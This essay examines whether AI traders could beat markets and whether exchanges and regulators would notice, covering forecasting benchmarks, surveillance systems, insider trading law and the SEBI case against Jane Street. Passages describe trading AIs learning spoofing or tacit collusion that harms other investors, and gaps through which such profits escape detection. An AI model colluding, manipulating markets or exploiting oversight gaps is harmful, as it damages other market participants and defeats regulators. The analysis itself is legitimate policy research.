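On questions about world events, AI is now roughly level with the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professionals with a team of the best AI bots. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI took third place in a Metaculus Cup earlier in 2026, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September.

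Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, arguing that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when it shouldn't. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about prices matters a great deal for trading.

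Traders can expect to make money from a forecast only if it is better than the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 70 cents. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 70% can't expect to profit from buying or selling it. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they could see. Of these, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

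Forecasting contests can also miss a real edge. If the true chance is *q* and the price is *p*, the expected squared error of the price is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster who knows *q* still has the first term, because the outcome is uncertain, so the forecaster's advantage is the second term, the square of the edge. With *q* at 73% and *p* at 70%, that advantage is 0.0009 on a score of about 0.2, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 3,500 independent questions. With 297 questions, only an edge of about 10 percentage points or more would stand out. Yet with an edge of 3 points, buying the contract at 70 cents would earn 3 cents on average, a return of more than 4%.

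The same gap between forecasts and prices exists for shares. Doug Clinton, who runs the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. If other investors expect the same thing, the share price already reflects it, and trading on the forecast earns nothing. In Wang's data, a headline's effect on the price was no longer measurable an hour after publication.

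### What large funds use AI for

Large investment firms use language models a lot, but the uses they describe in public are mostly aids to research and office work. Bridgewater's agents search more than 100 million documents and suggest questions for its investors to investigate, according to *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026). The same system supports economic forecasts and investment signals. Citadel Securities uses AI to spot internal projects that are heading for trouble. At Apollo, AI drafts a portfolio of several hundred loans in minutes instead of two or three days, and people finish it.

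Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research, but that the firm tells its stock-pickers to use AI to challenge their ideas instead of producing them. Balyasny likewise uses its merger forecasts to advise the people who make the trades. None of these accounts gives a trading return. The tools may well save money and help people find ideas sooner, but outsiders can't easily tell those benefits from a trading edge when only the firm sees the results.

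Several people who run computer-driven funds argue that AI hasn't changed who wins. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says the new tools may have led some people to set up simple models, but competing at the top still takes data, infrastructure and a lot of capital. His team has collected market data live for 20 years, so it knows what information it would have had on any past day. It also has records of its own trading costs, a kind of data nobody sells. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, adds that AI is poor at coming up with ideas because its training data contain far more bad trading research than good.

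Alentorn has $30 billion to pay for all this and an obvious reason to think it matters, but the merger study gives his argument some independent support. GPT-4o without the extra training scored 0.201, no better than the corrected market odds, and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 0.214 with the same documents. Training on half as many deals worsened the finished system's score from 0.151 to 0.177. In this case the advantage over the market came from specialist data and months of work with merger experts, and a more advanced general model couldn't replace them.

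### Would anyone know if it worked?

The failures may understate how well AI can trade, for two reasons. First, the models keep getting better. Forecasting bots closed a 20-point gap with professionals in about a year, while the Alpha Arena results come from models that are now a year old, and Wang left out the strongest models available. Second, Moran thinks a contest agent would do better inside a top hedge fund, with better research and cheaper execution.

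The other is secrecy. Somebody whose AI reliably beats the market has no reason to enter it in a $10,000 contest or publish its methods, since others would copy them and reduce the profit. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects that when one does work, "you will not hear about it for a while". So the public tests mostly cover strategies that aren't very profitable. They are good evidence that people can't get an edge just by giving a rented chatbot a trading account, but weak evidence about what the best firms have built privately.

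Secrecy doesn't make a hidden success likely. Record trading revenue at firms such as Jane Street could reflect an AI edge, but it could also reflect busy markets and well-timed investments in AI companies. DeepMind, Google's AI company, reportedly once tried to build a trading business, but it has published no trading results that would let anyone judge whether it had an edge.

### Knowing early what AI can do

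An AI developer could have an edge even if its AI is no good at trading, because it knows before anyone else what its next model can do, and that information can move prices. For example, someone who knew in advance how good and how cheap DeepSeek's R1 model was could have guessed that Nvidia's shares would fall, though probably not how far.

More recently, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. Before then, a small number of people at the companies and in the US government knew about findings that mattered to Bitcoin's price, but nothing suggests that anyone traded on them.

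Price impact would only slightly reduce profits from this kind of knowledge. Suppose a share trades $30 billion a day, has a daily volatility of 3%, and is going to fall 15% on an announcement. With *Y* at 1, a trader who shorts $3 billion of it beforehand, a tenth of the day's volume, loses about 0.6% to impact when selling and about the same when buying back. The trader would still make roughly $410 million. But such announcements are rare, their effect on prices is hard to predict, and insider trading law forbids much of the trading that could exploit them.

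Outsiders can try to get a similar edge, as the hedge fund Situational Awareness does, by judging public evidence about AI better than other investors. Trading firms also hire people who have worked on the technology. Former DeepMind scientists have moved to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, while OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from trading firms, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*.

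### When many traders have similar AI

If models do become good enough to find an edge, and everyone can rent them, crowding would use up nearly all of the profit. Under the square-root law, a hundred traders with the same forecast earn a combined total of only about 3% of what one would earn alone. A firm with a better AI would profit only from what its AI finds that the others don't.

Something like this may already have happened to trading on news. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes language models as good at predicting price movements from headlines, with a chart that runs from 2022 to early 2024. Wang found no such value in 2026. Perhaps so many traders now use AI to read headlines that the profit has gone, although the two tests differ in other ways and Wang looked only at very large companies.

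AI agents can also crowd into the same trade without an edge. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in DX Research Group's real-money trial bought the same memecoin within one hour. Over the three weeks, the accounts' holdings became more alike, and the researchers counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. All the accounts used the same model and very similar instructions, so agents from different developers would probably herd less.

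Even the layout of a screen can make agents act alike. DX Research Group's later system showed its agents a short list of the markets that had risen, fallen or traded the most. Nearly half of the agents' new positions were in markets on that list, about five times what random choice would give. The third-biggest riser, the last to make the list, attracted almost twice as many purchases as the fourth. Anyone who knew how the list worked could have guessed what many of the agents would buy next, and bought it first. If millions of people hand their savings to agents like these, traders with better AI may have a new source of profit.

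## What do exchanges and regulators look for?

Starting with a trader's first order, the exchange logs each order, the broker logs whose it was, and US regulators have data from both within days. Exchanges and regulators routinely search these records for signs of market abuse, which is illegal trading, chiefly manipulation and trading on inside information. This search, called surveillance, isn't designed to find unusually skilled traders. Whether it would expose someone with an AI lead depends on how closely skilled trading resembles market abuse, and on whether anyone can see the trader's profits as well as its orders.

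### Alerts on orders and prices

Exchanges and brokers run programs that raise an alert when a pattern of orders resembles a known kind of manipulation, such as spoofing. In the earlier example, a $50 share is on sale at $50.02. A spoofer who wants to buy 1,000 shares for less first offers 20,000 at $50.04, without meaning to sell any. Other traders see what looks like a big seller and lower their prices. The spoofer buys at $49.98 and cancels the fake order, saving 4 cents a share, or $40. Doing this thousands of times a day can pay well. The programs try to catch it by searching for traders who keep canceling large orders on one side of the market just after trading on the other.

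These alerts don't measure profit. An exchange sees only its own market, so it can't tell whether a purchase opened a position or closed one, or whether the trader was offsetting a bet elsewhere. An AI that forecast well and placed ordinary orders might set off very few alerts, however much it made.

Investigators checking for insider trading are more likely to notice it. After a takeover bid or surprising results move a share price, they look for accounts that bought or sold just before the news. They may send the company a list of names and ask whether any of its insiders recognize one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of securities markets, also searches for people whose bets succeed improbably often across many companies. If people guessed at random which way 20 share prices would move after announcements, only about two in 10,000 would get at least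 18 right. An AI that was very good at predicting company results would leave the same pattern as an insider, and its owner might have to explain how it chose its trades.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, does much of the daily searching for suspicious trading in the US. The securities industry funds it to police brokers. It also watches trading on 35 share and options exchanges under contract, and its AI programs review hundreds of billions of market events a day for fraud and manipulation. Brokers run their own checks, but McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, reports that FINRA keeps finding poorly tuned alerts and too few reviews that compare different products or customers. These weaknesses make it harder for any one broker to understand a trader that splits its business among several.

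In the European Union and Britain, brokers and trading venues must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report as soon as they reasonably suspect market abuse, however small the trade. They must not warn the customer. Firms there also report all their trades by the end of the next working day, with codes that identify the client and any algorithm behind the decision. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator, which can ask for a description of the strategy. So a European regulator could ask how an AI makes money without first accusing anyone of an offense.

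### Following one trader across the market

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the main US tool for following a trader across exchanges and brokers. It records orders in US shares and listed options, including every change, cancellation and trade. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). That is about 611 billion per trading day, compared with the 58 billion forecast in the system's 2016 plan. Exchanges and brokers must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade. Regulators get the raw data a day later, and a corrected version, with each order's steps linked, six days after the trade.

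In January 2026, the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove customers' names, addresses and birth years from the CAT. Regulators can still follow a customer by a code derived from a tax number, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. They make many of these requests through electronic blue sheets, a system that covers completed trades and includes names and taxpayer numbers.

Foreign customers are harder to follow, because someone who shows different identity documents to different brokers can end up with several codes. The SEC acknowledges that this could hide the full extent of a person's trading. The CAT also excludes futures, bonds and currencies. If a fund buys shares and sells index futures against them, the CAT shows only the shares, and the profit calculated from those may be very different from what the fund made on the whole trade.

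The exchanges and brokers have spent years arguing about who should pay for the CAT. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan as arbitrary but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC replaced it with a two-year plan that splits costs equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. A brokers' association and Citadel Securities have challenged that plan too.

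In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and paying for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would keep supplying substantially the same data, and that comments are due by January 25, 2027. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had already warned that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The proposal wouldn't much change what regulators can see, but the system would depend on Congress continuing to fund it.

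### Reports of positions and holdings

Large traders also have to identify themselves or report what they hold. The main US requirements are:

| Report | Who is covered | What it shows | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-trader registration | Anyone trading at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | Who the trader is, with a number that its brokers attach to its trades | Promptly after crossing the threshold; the SEC requests trades from brokers |
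| Large options positions | Accounts with 200 or more contracts on the same side of the market | Positions in each option | Daily |
| Large futures positions | Traders above a level set for each contract | Positions in each contract | Daily |
| Form 13F (public) | Managers with at least $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities | Holdings at the end of the quarter, excluding short positions | Within 45 days |
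| Form PF (confidential) | Registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | Fund size, borrowing and results | Within 60 days of each quarter for large hedge fund advisers; yearly for most others |

The large-trader threshold is low compared with the trading needed to get rich. The trader with a 0.2% edge in every US share makes about $0.46 billion a year after paying to exit its positions. To do that, it buys about $2.8 billion of shares a day, roughly 140 times the daily threshold. A trader that successful has to register, but the SEC can't tell from the registration whether the trader is making money.

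Form 13F shows little about fast traders. If a fund replaces all its holdings 50 times a year, its four lists a year omit most of what it bought, and the fund has probably sold everything on a list by the time anyone reads it. The form shows more about a trader with a large edge on trades that last months, who may still hold the same shares when rivals see the filing and copy the trade.

Form PF is the only report in the table that includes results, and it may soon cover fewer funds. In April 2026 the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion (Morgan Lewis, *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens*, 2026). The threshold for a large hedge fund adviser would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. The proposal would also drop data on how much a fund's performance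 varies (Majka, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Form PF Reporting Requirements*, 2026), although steady returns are among the few signs of an unusual edge. The regulators have also delayed an earlier expansion of the form four times, most recently to July 2027 (Chief Investment Officer, *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027*).

Form PF is mainly meant to help regulators spot funds that might endanger the financial system. Under rules adopted in 2023, a large hedge fund adviser must generally report within 72 hours if one of its larger funds loses 20% of its value in ten business days, but no similar rule covers a 20% gain. Firms that trade only their own money don't file Form PF, so the owner of a superior AI could avoid it by taking no outside investors.

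### What the law forbids

US law doesn't limit how much anyone may earn by trading, but it forbids manipulation, such as placing false orders or trading to push a price to an artificial level. Price impact by itself isn't manipulation, because every large buyer raises prices. Whether trading counts as manipulation usually depends on whether the trader meant to mislead others or distort the price. This was a central issue in the Indian regulator's 2025 order against Jane Street.

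Insider trading law restricts the information a trader may use. In the US, the offense depends on a breach of duty. A company's executives can't trade its shares on important facts it hasn't published, and someone entrusted with another person's secret can't trade on it without telling that person. Anyone who works out the same fact from public documents may trade on it. Balyasny's system for estimating merger odds does this kind of research, and it would remain legal even if it became right 99% of the time. European law is stricter because a person can break it without breaching a duty, but it also permits research based on public information.

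An AI developer still has to be careful where its information comes from. Lawyers and bankers, for example, may put confidential merger documents into its chatbot. If the developer's trading arm bought the target's shares based on those documents, it would be misusing its customers' secrets, and having an extremely capable model wouldn't be a defense.

### Can a firm's own secrets bar it from trading?

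Insider trading law is also relevant to the advantage an AI developer gets from knowing early what its next model can do. For example, a developer might build a model that can replace a software company's main product, and expect the company's shares to fall when the model is released. The closest legal precedent is SEC v. Panuwat, which concerned a drug company employee.

In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Minutes later he bought options on another drug company, Incyte, apparently expecting its shares to rise on the news. They did, and he made about $107,000. In April 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading, even though his inside information was about Medivation. The trial judge reasoned that the two companies belonged to the same small part of the industry, so news about one mattered to the other (The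 Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*). The judge later fined him three times his profit.

The appeal depends largely on Medivation's policy, which barred staff from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company" and then listed competitors, suppliers and other business partners. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and didn't cover Incyte, while the SEC treats it as a set of examples. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that the appeals judges were divided at a hearing in June 2026. One called the SEC's reading a stretch and asked whether a written policy should override a general duty to keep an employer's secrets. Another thought the people who wrote the policy had known what they were doing, and doubted that Panuwat's evidence about its meaning would have helped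 him. The court had not ruled by early December.

A ruling against Panuwat wouldn't necessarily prevent the AI developer from trading. Panuwat allegedly breached a duty to his employer, but a company can't breach a duty to itself by using its own secret. Companies planning a takeover often buy some of the target's shares before announcing a bid, which US law generally allows within limits. Similarly, the AI developer could probably short the software company's shares (borrow and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply), provided that no partner or customer had given it any of its information in confidence.

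An AI developer's staff couldn't safely make the same trade for themselves without permission. The developer would also break the law if it traded its own shares on the secret, and might break it by shorting the software company in Europe, where insider trading doesn't require a breach of duty. The legal risk therefore depends on who trades, where, and whose secrets they use. US law leaves much more room for a company to profit from its own unpublished AI results than for an employee to do so.

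### Screening for returns that look too good

The SEC once ran a program that started from unusual returns. After the Madoff fraud, its head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, told Congress in March 2011 that his staff were canvassing all hedge funds for "aberrational performance". His example was funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%, as Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Division to Focus on Hedge Funds That Outperform the Market* recounts.

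Beating an index by 3 percentage points in one year is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a manager has no skill, and the gap between the fund's return and the index's averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points a year. The fund still has a 38% chance of winning by at least 3 points in any one year and a 5.6% chance of doing so three years running. Out of 10,000 such funds, about 560 would win by that much in all three years. The same lead is much stronger evidence if the fund's return usually stays close to the index's. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a 3-point lead would be three standard deviations above zero, which a manager without skill would rarely achieve.

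The Aberrational Performance Inquiry, as the program was called, compared a fund's returns with its stated strategy and with other benchmarks. In December 2011 the SEC (2011) announced four of the cases it had produced:

- At the Millennium Global Emerging Credit Fund, the SEC accused a portfolio manager and a broker of supplying made-up prices for two rarely traded holdings. The fund overvalued them by as much as $163 million, and its inflated returns helped it attract at least $410 million of new money.
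- ThinkStrategy, which managed about $520 million at its peak, had overstated a fund's performance and made its returns look steadier than they were, according to the SEC.
- Solaris had secretly put more than $3.6 million of its fund's money into a struggling company whose chairman ran Solaris.
- LeadDog had misled investors about conflicts of interest and about how easily they could withdraw their money.

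Two of these cases involved inflated returns, and in the others the screen seems to have led investigators to a different kind of misconduct. None of the managers was accused of trading too well. The announcement doesn't include the number of honest funds the SEC investigated, so outsiders can't calculate how often the screen was wrong. Aberrational performance was still among the SEC's examination priorities for 2013, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. It isn't publicly clear whether the inquiry continues, under that name or another.

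The finance researchers Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool have published more detailed warning signs. In 2009 they showed that hedge funds reported far more small monthly gains than small losses, as though some managers had nudged slightly negative results above zero. Skill is a poor explanation, because the gap disappeared in the months before an audit. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (2012) adds other signs, including returns that follow the previous month's too closely, have little relation to any market, repeat the same figures or include too few losses. Funds that had faced legal or regulatory charges showed such signs more often than other funds.

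But most of the funds that such tests flag may be honest. A test at the usual 5% level flags one honest fund in 20 by design, and if a regulator runs ten independent tests, about 40% of honest funds fail at least one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 funds are frauds, and that a single test catches half of them. It flags 50 frauds and 495 honest funds, so only about 9% of the flagged funds are frauds. A regulator can reasonably use the test to choose which funds to visit first, but a flag doesn't prove that a fund is a fraud.

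A superior AI would probably show some of these signs without cheating. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 6 would lose money in only about one month in 24, compared with more than one in three for a fund with a ratio of 1. The AI's returns might also barely correlate with the market's. But it would have no reason to turn small losses into small gains, and an auditor could check its holdings and cash. An inspection for fraud could therefore reveal that the profits were real, which the owner might want to hide even more.

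This approach works only if there are returns to examine. Hedge funds publish or circulate theirs because they want clients. Someone who trades only their own money can keep the results from everyone except lenders, accountants and tax authorities, and wouldn't appear in a database of hedge fund returns.

### How long before a record stands out?

Suppose a regulator does have everyone's returns. After *T* years, a trader with Sharpe ratio *S* should be about *S*√*T* standard deviations ahead of luck, a number that statisticians call *t*. The time to reach a chosen *t* is therefore

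*T* = (*t*/*S*)²

An unskilled trader has about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching *t* = 3 by luck, so a score that high is persuasive if the regulator already suspected the trader for another reason. But if the regulator searches 10,000 unskilled funds, 13 or 14 of them should reach *t* = 3 by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the regulator has to raise the threshold to about 4.4, which more than doubles the time it has to wait.

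| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach *t* = 3 | Time to stand out among 10,000 funds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 years | 78 years |
| 1 | 9 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 2.25 years | 4.9 years |
| 4 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 6.5 months |

About half of such traders will have cleared the bar by these times, with luck making some earlier and others later. The formula also assumes that each month's return is independent of the others and that returns follow a bell curve. A trader who makes small, steady profits while risking a rare, disastrous loss can look very skilled until that loss happens.

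A prime broker needs less time than a national regulator because it compares fewer traders. With 100 clients, a bar of about 3.3 is enough, and a client with a Sharpe ratio of 2 reaches it after about 2.7 years. Having daily data doesn't make the broker's estimate of a client's average return much more precise over the same period, but the broker doesn't have to wait for a filing.

Exchanges may now delete the CAT's data after three years, which also limits what regulators can detect. Even if regulators could work out everyone's profits from the CAT, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 to stand out among 10,000 traders in that time. Regulators can save the results for people they already suspect, but if they first suspect someone in year five, they can't recover the records already deleted.

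A high Sharpe ratio also isn't unique to superior AI. Virtu, an American market maker, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. If its daily results followed a bell curve, its Sharpe ratio was about 50, enough to pass the threshold of 4.4 in roughly two trading days. Ranking traders by Sharpe ratio would therefore put market makers at the top. To notice a new kind of AI trader, regulators would have to compare it with firms doing similar business. For example, a record like Virtu's would be far stranger from an account that holds positions for weeks than from a market maker. This comparison is difficult if regulators don't know what the AI trader is doing.

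*t* also doesn't depend on how much money the trader makes. An account that earns $50,000 a year can have the same *t* as one that earns $5 billion, though people will care more about the second. An AI with a high Sharpe ratio could have a statistically unusual record within months. Whether anyone notices depends much more on who has the return data and what they are looking for.

### When nobody can prove intent

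A regulator may find a suspicious pattern and still be unable to show that anyone meant to break the law. The US law against spoofing forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted of this crime, partly on testimony from the programmer he had hired, who described how Coscia wanted the software to work. If an AI learns by trial and error that placing and canceling orders is profitable, there may be no such instructions. Prosecutors would then need other evidence, such as messages showing that the owner knew what the AI was doing and let it continue. European rules are easier to apply because misleading orders can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended.

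Collusion is even harder to deal with, because algorithms might learn it without any contact between their owners. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market with several informed traders, noise traders and a market maker. Each informed trader is a simple learning program that tries different order sizes and records which have earned the most in which conditions. The programs don't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they learn to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would and earn more as a result.

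This happens in two ways. When prices aren't too noisy, a program can detect from the price that somebody has traded too aggressively. The programs learn to respond by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which makes it unprofitable to trade too aggressively in the first place. When prices are noisier, the programs reach a similar result through what Dou and colleagues call artificial stupidity. A program tries a large order, loses money through bad luck and then avoids large orders, so it never learns that they would have been profitable on average. If every program makes the same mistake, they all trade cautiously and all benefit.

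Collusion could restore much of the profit that traders would otherwise lose to crowding once many firms have similar AI. Ten competing traders with the same forecast together earn only 29% of what one could make alone. If they learned to keep their combined orders at the single trader's best size, they would earn all of it, about 3.4 times as much. Two traders would earn only about 16% more by doing the same. Other investors would be worse off, since prices in the simulations become less informative and the market becomes harder to trade in.

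Under US antitrust law, collusion is generally illegal only if competitors agreed to it, and these programs never make an agreement. Each owner could truthfully say that its AI only tried to maximize its own profit. A regulator with order records might see several firms holding back at the same moments, but firms with similar data and models could also do this because they assessed the risk the same way.

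The simulations show that trading programs can learn to collude, but not how common this is. The programs are much simpler than modern AI, and they train for a very long time in a market whose rules never change. In a real market, another firm with the same forecast could enter and trade more aggressively, at least until its own program learned to hold back. A firm with an AI lead would have less to gain from colluding, because few others would be making the same forecasts.

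## How have very large trading profits come to light?

Exchanges and regulators search mainly for forbidden kinds of trading, and few people outside a firm can see what it earns, so past cases give a better idea of who notices very large profits, how soon, and what reveals them. Jane Street's profits in India became public through a slip in a New York courtroom. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI's progress, was open about its success, but rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against it. Renaissance had to explain its profits because of how it paid tax on them. Bernard Madoff invented the steady profits he reported, and regulators failed to stop him for years despite detailed warnings.

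### A slip in court

Jane Street made ₹365.02 billion (about $4.3 billion at 85 rupees to the dollar) in India from January 2023 to March 2025. The firm made $5.1 billion on index options and lost around $0.9 billion on shares and futures.

In April 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge fund firm Millennium and two former Jane Street traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking an "immensely valuable" strategy. Jane Street blacked out most of the description in its court filing, but at a hearing on April 19 it was disclosed by mistake that the strategy traded options in India and had made $1 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Millennium Slams Jane Street ‘Gamesmanship’ in Secrets Case* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the $1 billion was the profit for 2023 alone, and that the two sides settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms.

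Jane Street said it detected Millennium's use of its strategy when its own profits from the strategy fell by 50%, which it thought only a competitor using the same strategy could explain. The square-root law predicts a similar fall, because two traders who share an edge should each earn 43% of what one would earn alone. But the defendants' lawyers replied that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the two traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). A sudden fall in profits may be a sign of a new rival, but it can have many other causes. Jane Street also knew where its traders had gone, so it had an obvious suspect.

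Press reports of the hearing reached the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator. In July 2025 SEBI issued an order against Jane Street, which the National Stock Exchange (NSE) circulated to its members as NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI begins the order by naming two press articles about the lawsuit as the reason for its inquiry. The main dates are:

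| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | SEBI starts looking at Jane Street's trades after the press reports |
| July 2024 | SEBI asks the NSE to check the trades for market abuse |
| August 2024 | Jane Street explains its trades to SEBI |
| November 2024 | The NSE delivers its report |
| December 2024 | SEBI notices unusual volatility on days when options expire, and sets up a new team |
| February 2025 | The NSE, on SEBI's instructions, warns Jane Street to avoid very large positions and certain trading patterns |
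| May 2025 | SEBI sees Jane Street taking very large positions again |
| July 3, 2025 | SEBI bars the firm from trading and orders it to hand over its alleged illegal gains |

By the time of the hearing, Jane Street had been making money on this scale for at least 15 months. The exchange had the records throughout that time and could calculate the firm's profit in each type of contract when asked. SEBI does not mention any alert about those profits before April 2024.

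A rival may have noticed sooner. Mayank Bansal, who runs a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates, says he saw strange prices on expiry days from July 2023 and gave SEBI a presentation about them in December 2024. Business Today reported his account in *'It was like real estate at ₹100'* (2025) but could not verify it. SEBI's list of dates doesn't include a complaint, although SEBI set up its new team in the month Bansal says he gave his presentation. Even by his account, about 17 months passed between his first suspicions and the presentation.

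### Choosing days by profit

SEBI used Jane Street's profits to decide which trades to examine. It concentrated on Bank Nifty options, which had brought in 40% of the firm's profit from index options. Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Officials ranked every trading day by Jane Street's profit on these options and took the top 30. Nineteen of them were expiry days, when an option's final value depends on where the index closes. After studying the trades minute by minute, the officials kept 17 of these days and added one from their earlier review.

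SEBI said that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality" and that its findings rest entirely on how Jane Street traded. Under that principle, an honest trader with a large edge would still have to explain its most profitable days to investigators.

Choosing days this way also makes the evidence harder to interpret. On a firm's most profitable days, the index will usually have moved in favor of its options, whether or not the firm caused the move. A fairer test would include any days when Jane Street traded in the same pattern and lost money.

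### What SEBI says happened

The most profitable day was January 17, 2024, when Jane Street made about $86 million on Bank Nifty options. The index had opened more than 3% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought $514 million of bank shares and futures on them. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in nearly every share it bought.

During the same hours it bought put options, which gain when the index falls, and sold call options, which gain when it rises. Together these were a $3.8 billion bet that the index would fall, more than seven times what it had spent on shares and futures. In the afternoon it sold nearly all the shares and futures. The index closed near the day's low, and the profit on the options far exceeded the loss on the shares and futures.

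SEBI argues that the morning purchases were meant to hold up the index, so that other people would pay too much for calls and accept too little for puts. Far more people could see the index than traded the shares in it. About 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options that day, but only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. Measured by the value of the underlying shares, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the shares themselves.

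Price impact normally costs a trader money, but a trader can profit from it by moving a small market and betting in a much larger one linked to it. Jane Street's morning purchases were about 6% of the day's trading in the 12 shares and their futures. Under the square-root law, with volatility of 2% a day and *Y* at 1, they would have raised prices by about 0.5%. That rise would be worth at most $19 million on a $3.8 billion position, while the price impact of buying the shares and selling them again would cost only about $3.4 million.

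By this estimate, the scheme would have made money, but less than a quarter of the day's $86 million profit. The rest would have come from a fall in the index that Jane Street predicted or was lucky to catch. The estimate is rough, and manipulation can be illegal even if it produced only part of the profit.

SEBI's own measure of price impact is much less convincing. It adds up the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade just before it. Bank Nifty opened at about 46,600 that morning, yet by this measure Jane Street pushed it up by about 49,000 points while everyone else pushed it down by slightly more.

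The $50 share from earlier examples shows how such a number can arise. Suppose one person keeps selling at $50.00 and another keeps buying at $50.02. Each purchase counts as raising the price by 2 cents, and each sale as lowering it by 2 cents. After a thousand rounds, the buyer has by this count raised the price by $20, though the share still trades between $50.00 and $50.02. SEBI's measure shows that Jane Street was in a hurry to buy, but not how far it moved the index.

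The pattern of trading is stronger evidence. SEBI found the same morning purchases and afternoon sales on 15 of the 18 days, and Jane Street lost about $23 million on these shares and futures over the 15 days. One innocent explanation would be that options were expensive compared with shares, so the firm bought shares and sold options. But then the two positions should have been about the same size, and on January 17 one was seven times the other.

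SEBI accuses the firm of trading heavily toward the close on the other three days, and on three more in May 2025, to influence the index level that determined how much its options paid out. The May trades came after the NSE's warning.

SEBI ordered Jane Street to deposit ₹4,843 crore (about $570 million), the amount it allegedly gained illegally on 21 days. The 18 of those days before April 2025 account for only about 12% of the firm's $4.3 billion profit. SEBI says it still has to investigate the other days. So far, most of the profit has come to light without anyone showing that the trading behind it broke a rule.

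### The defense and the appeal

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that bank shares had risen when the firm sold them (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports the firm's claim that the NSE's report from November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department a month later, both covering trading from January 2023 to April 2024, found no evidence of manipulation. If the firm describes the reports correctly, surveillance staff saw nothing wrong with the trades behind one of the world's most profitable strategies, even though they knew whose trades they were examining.

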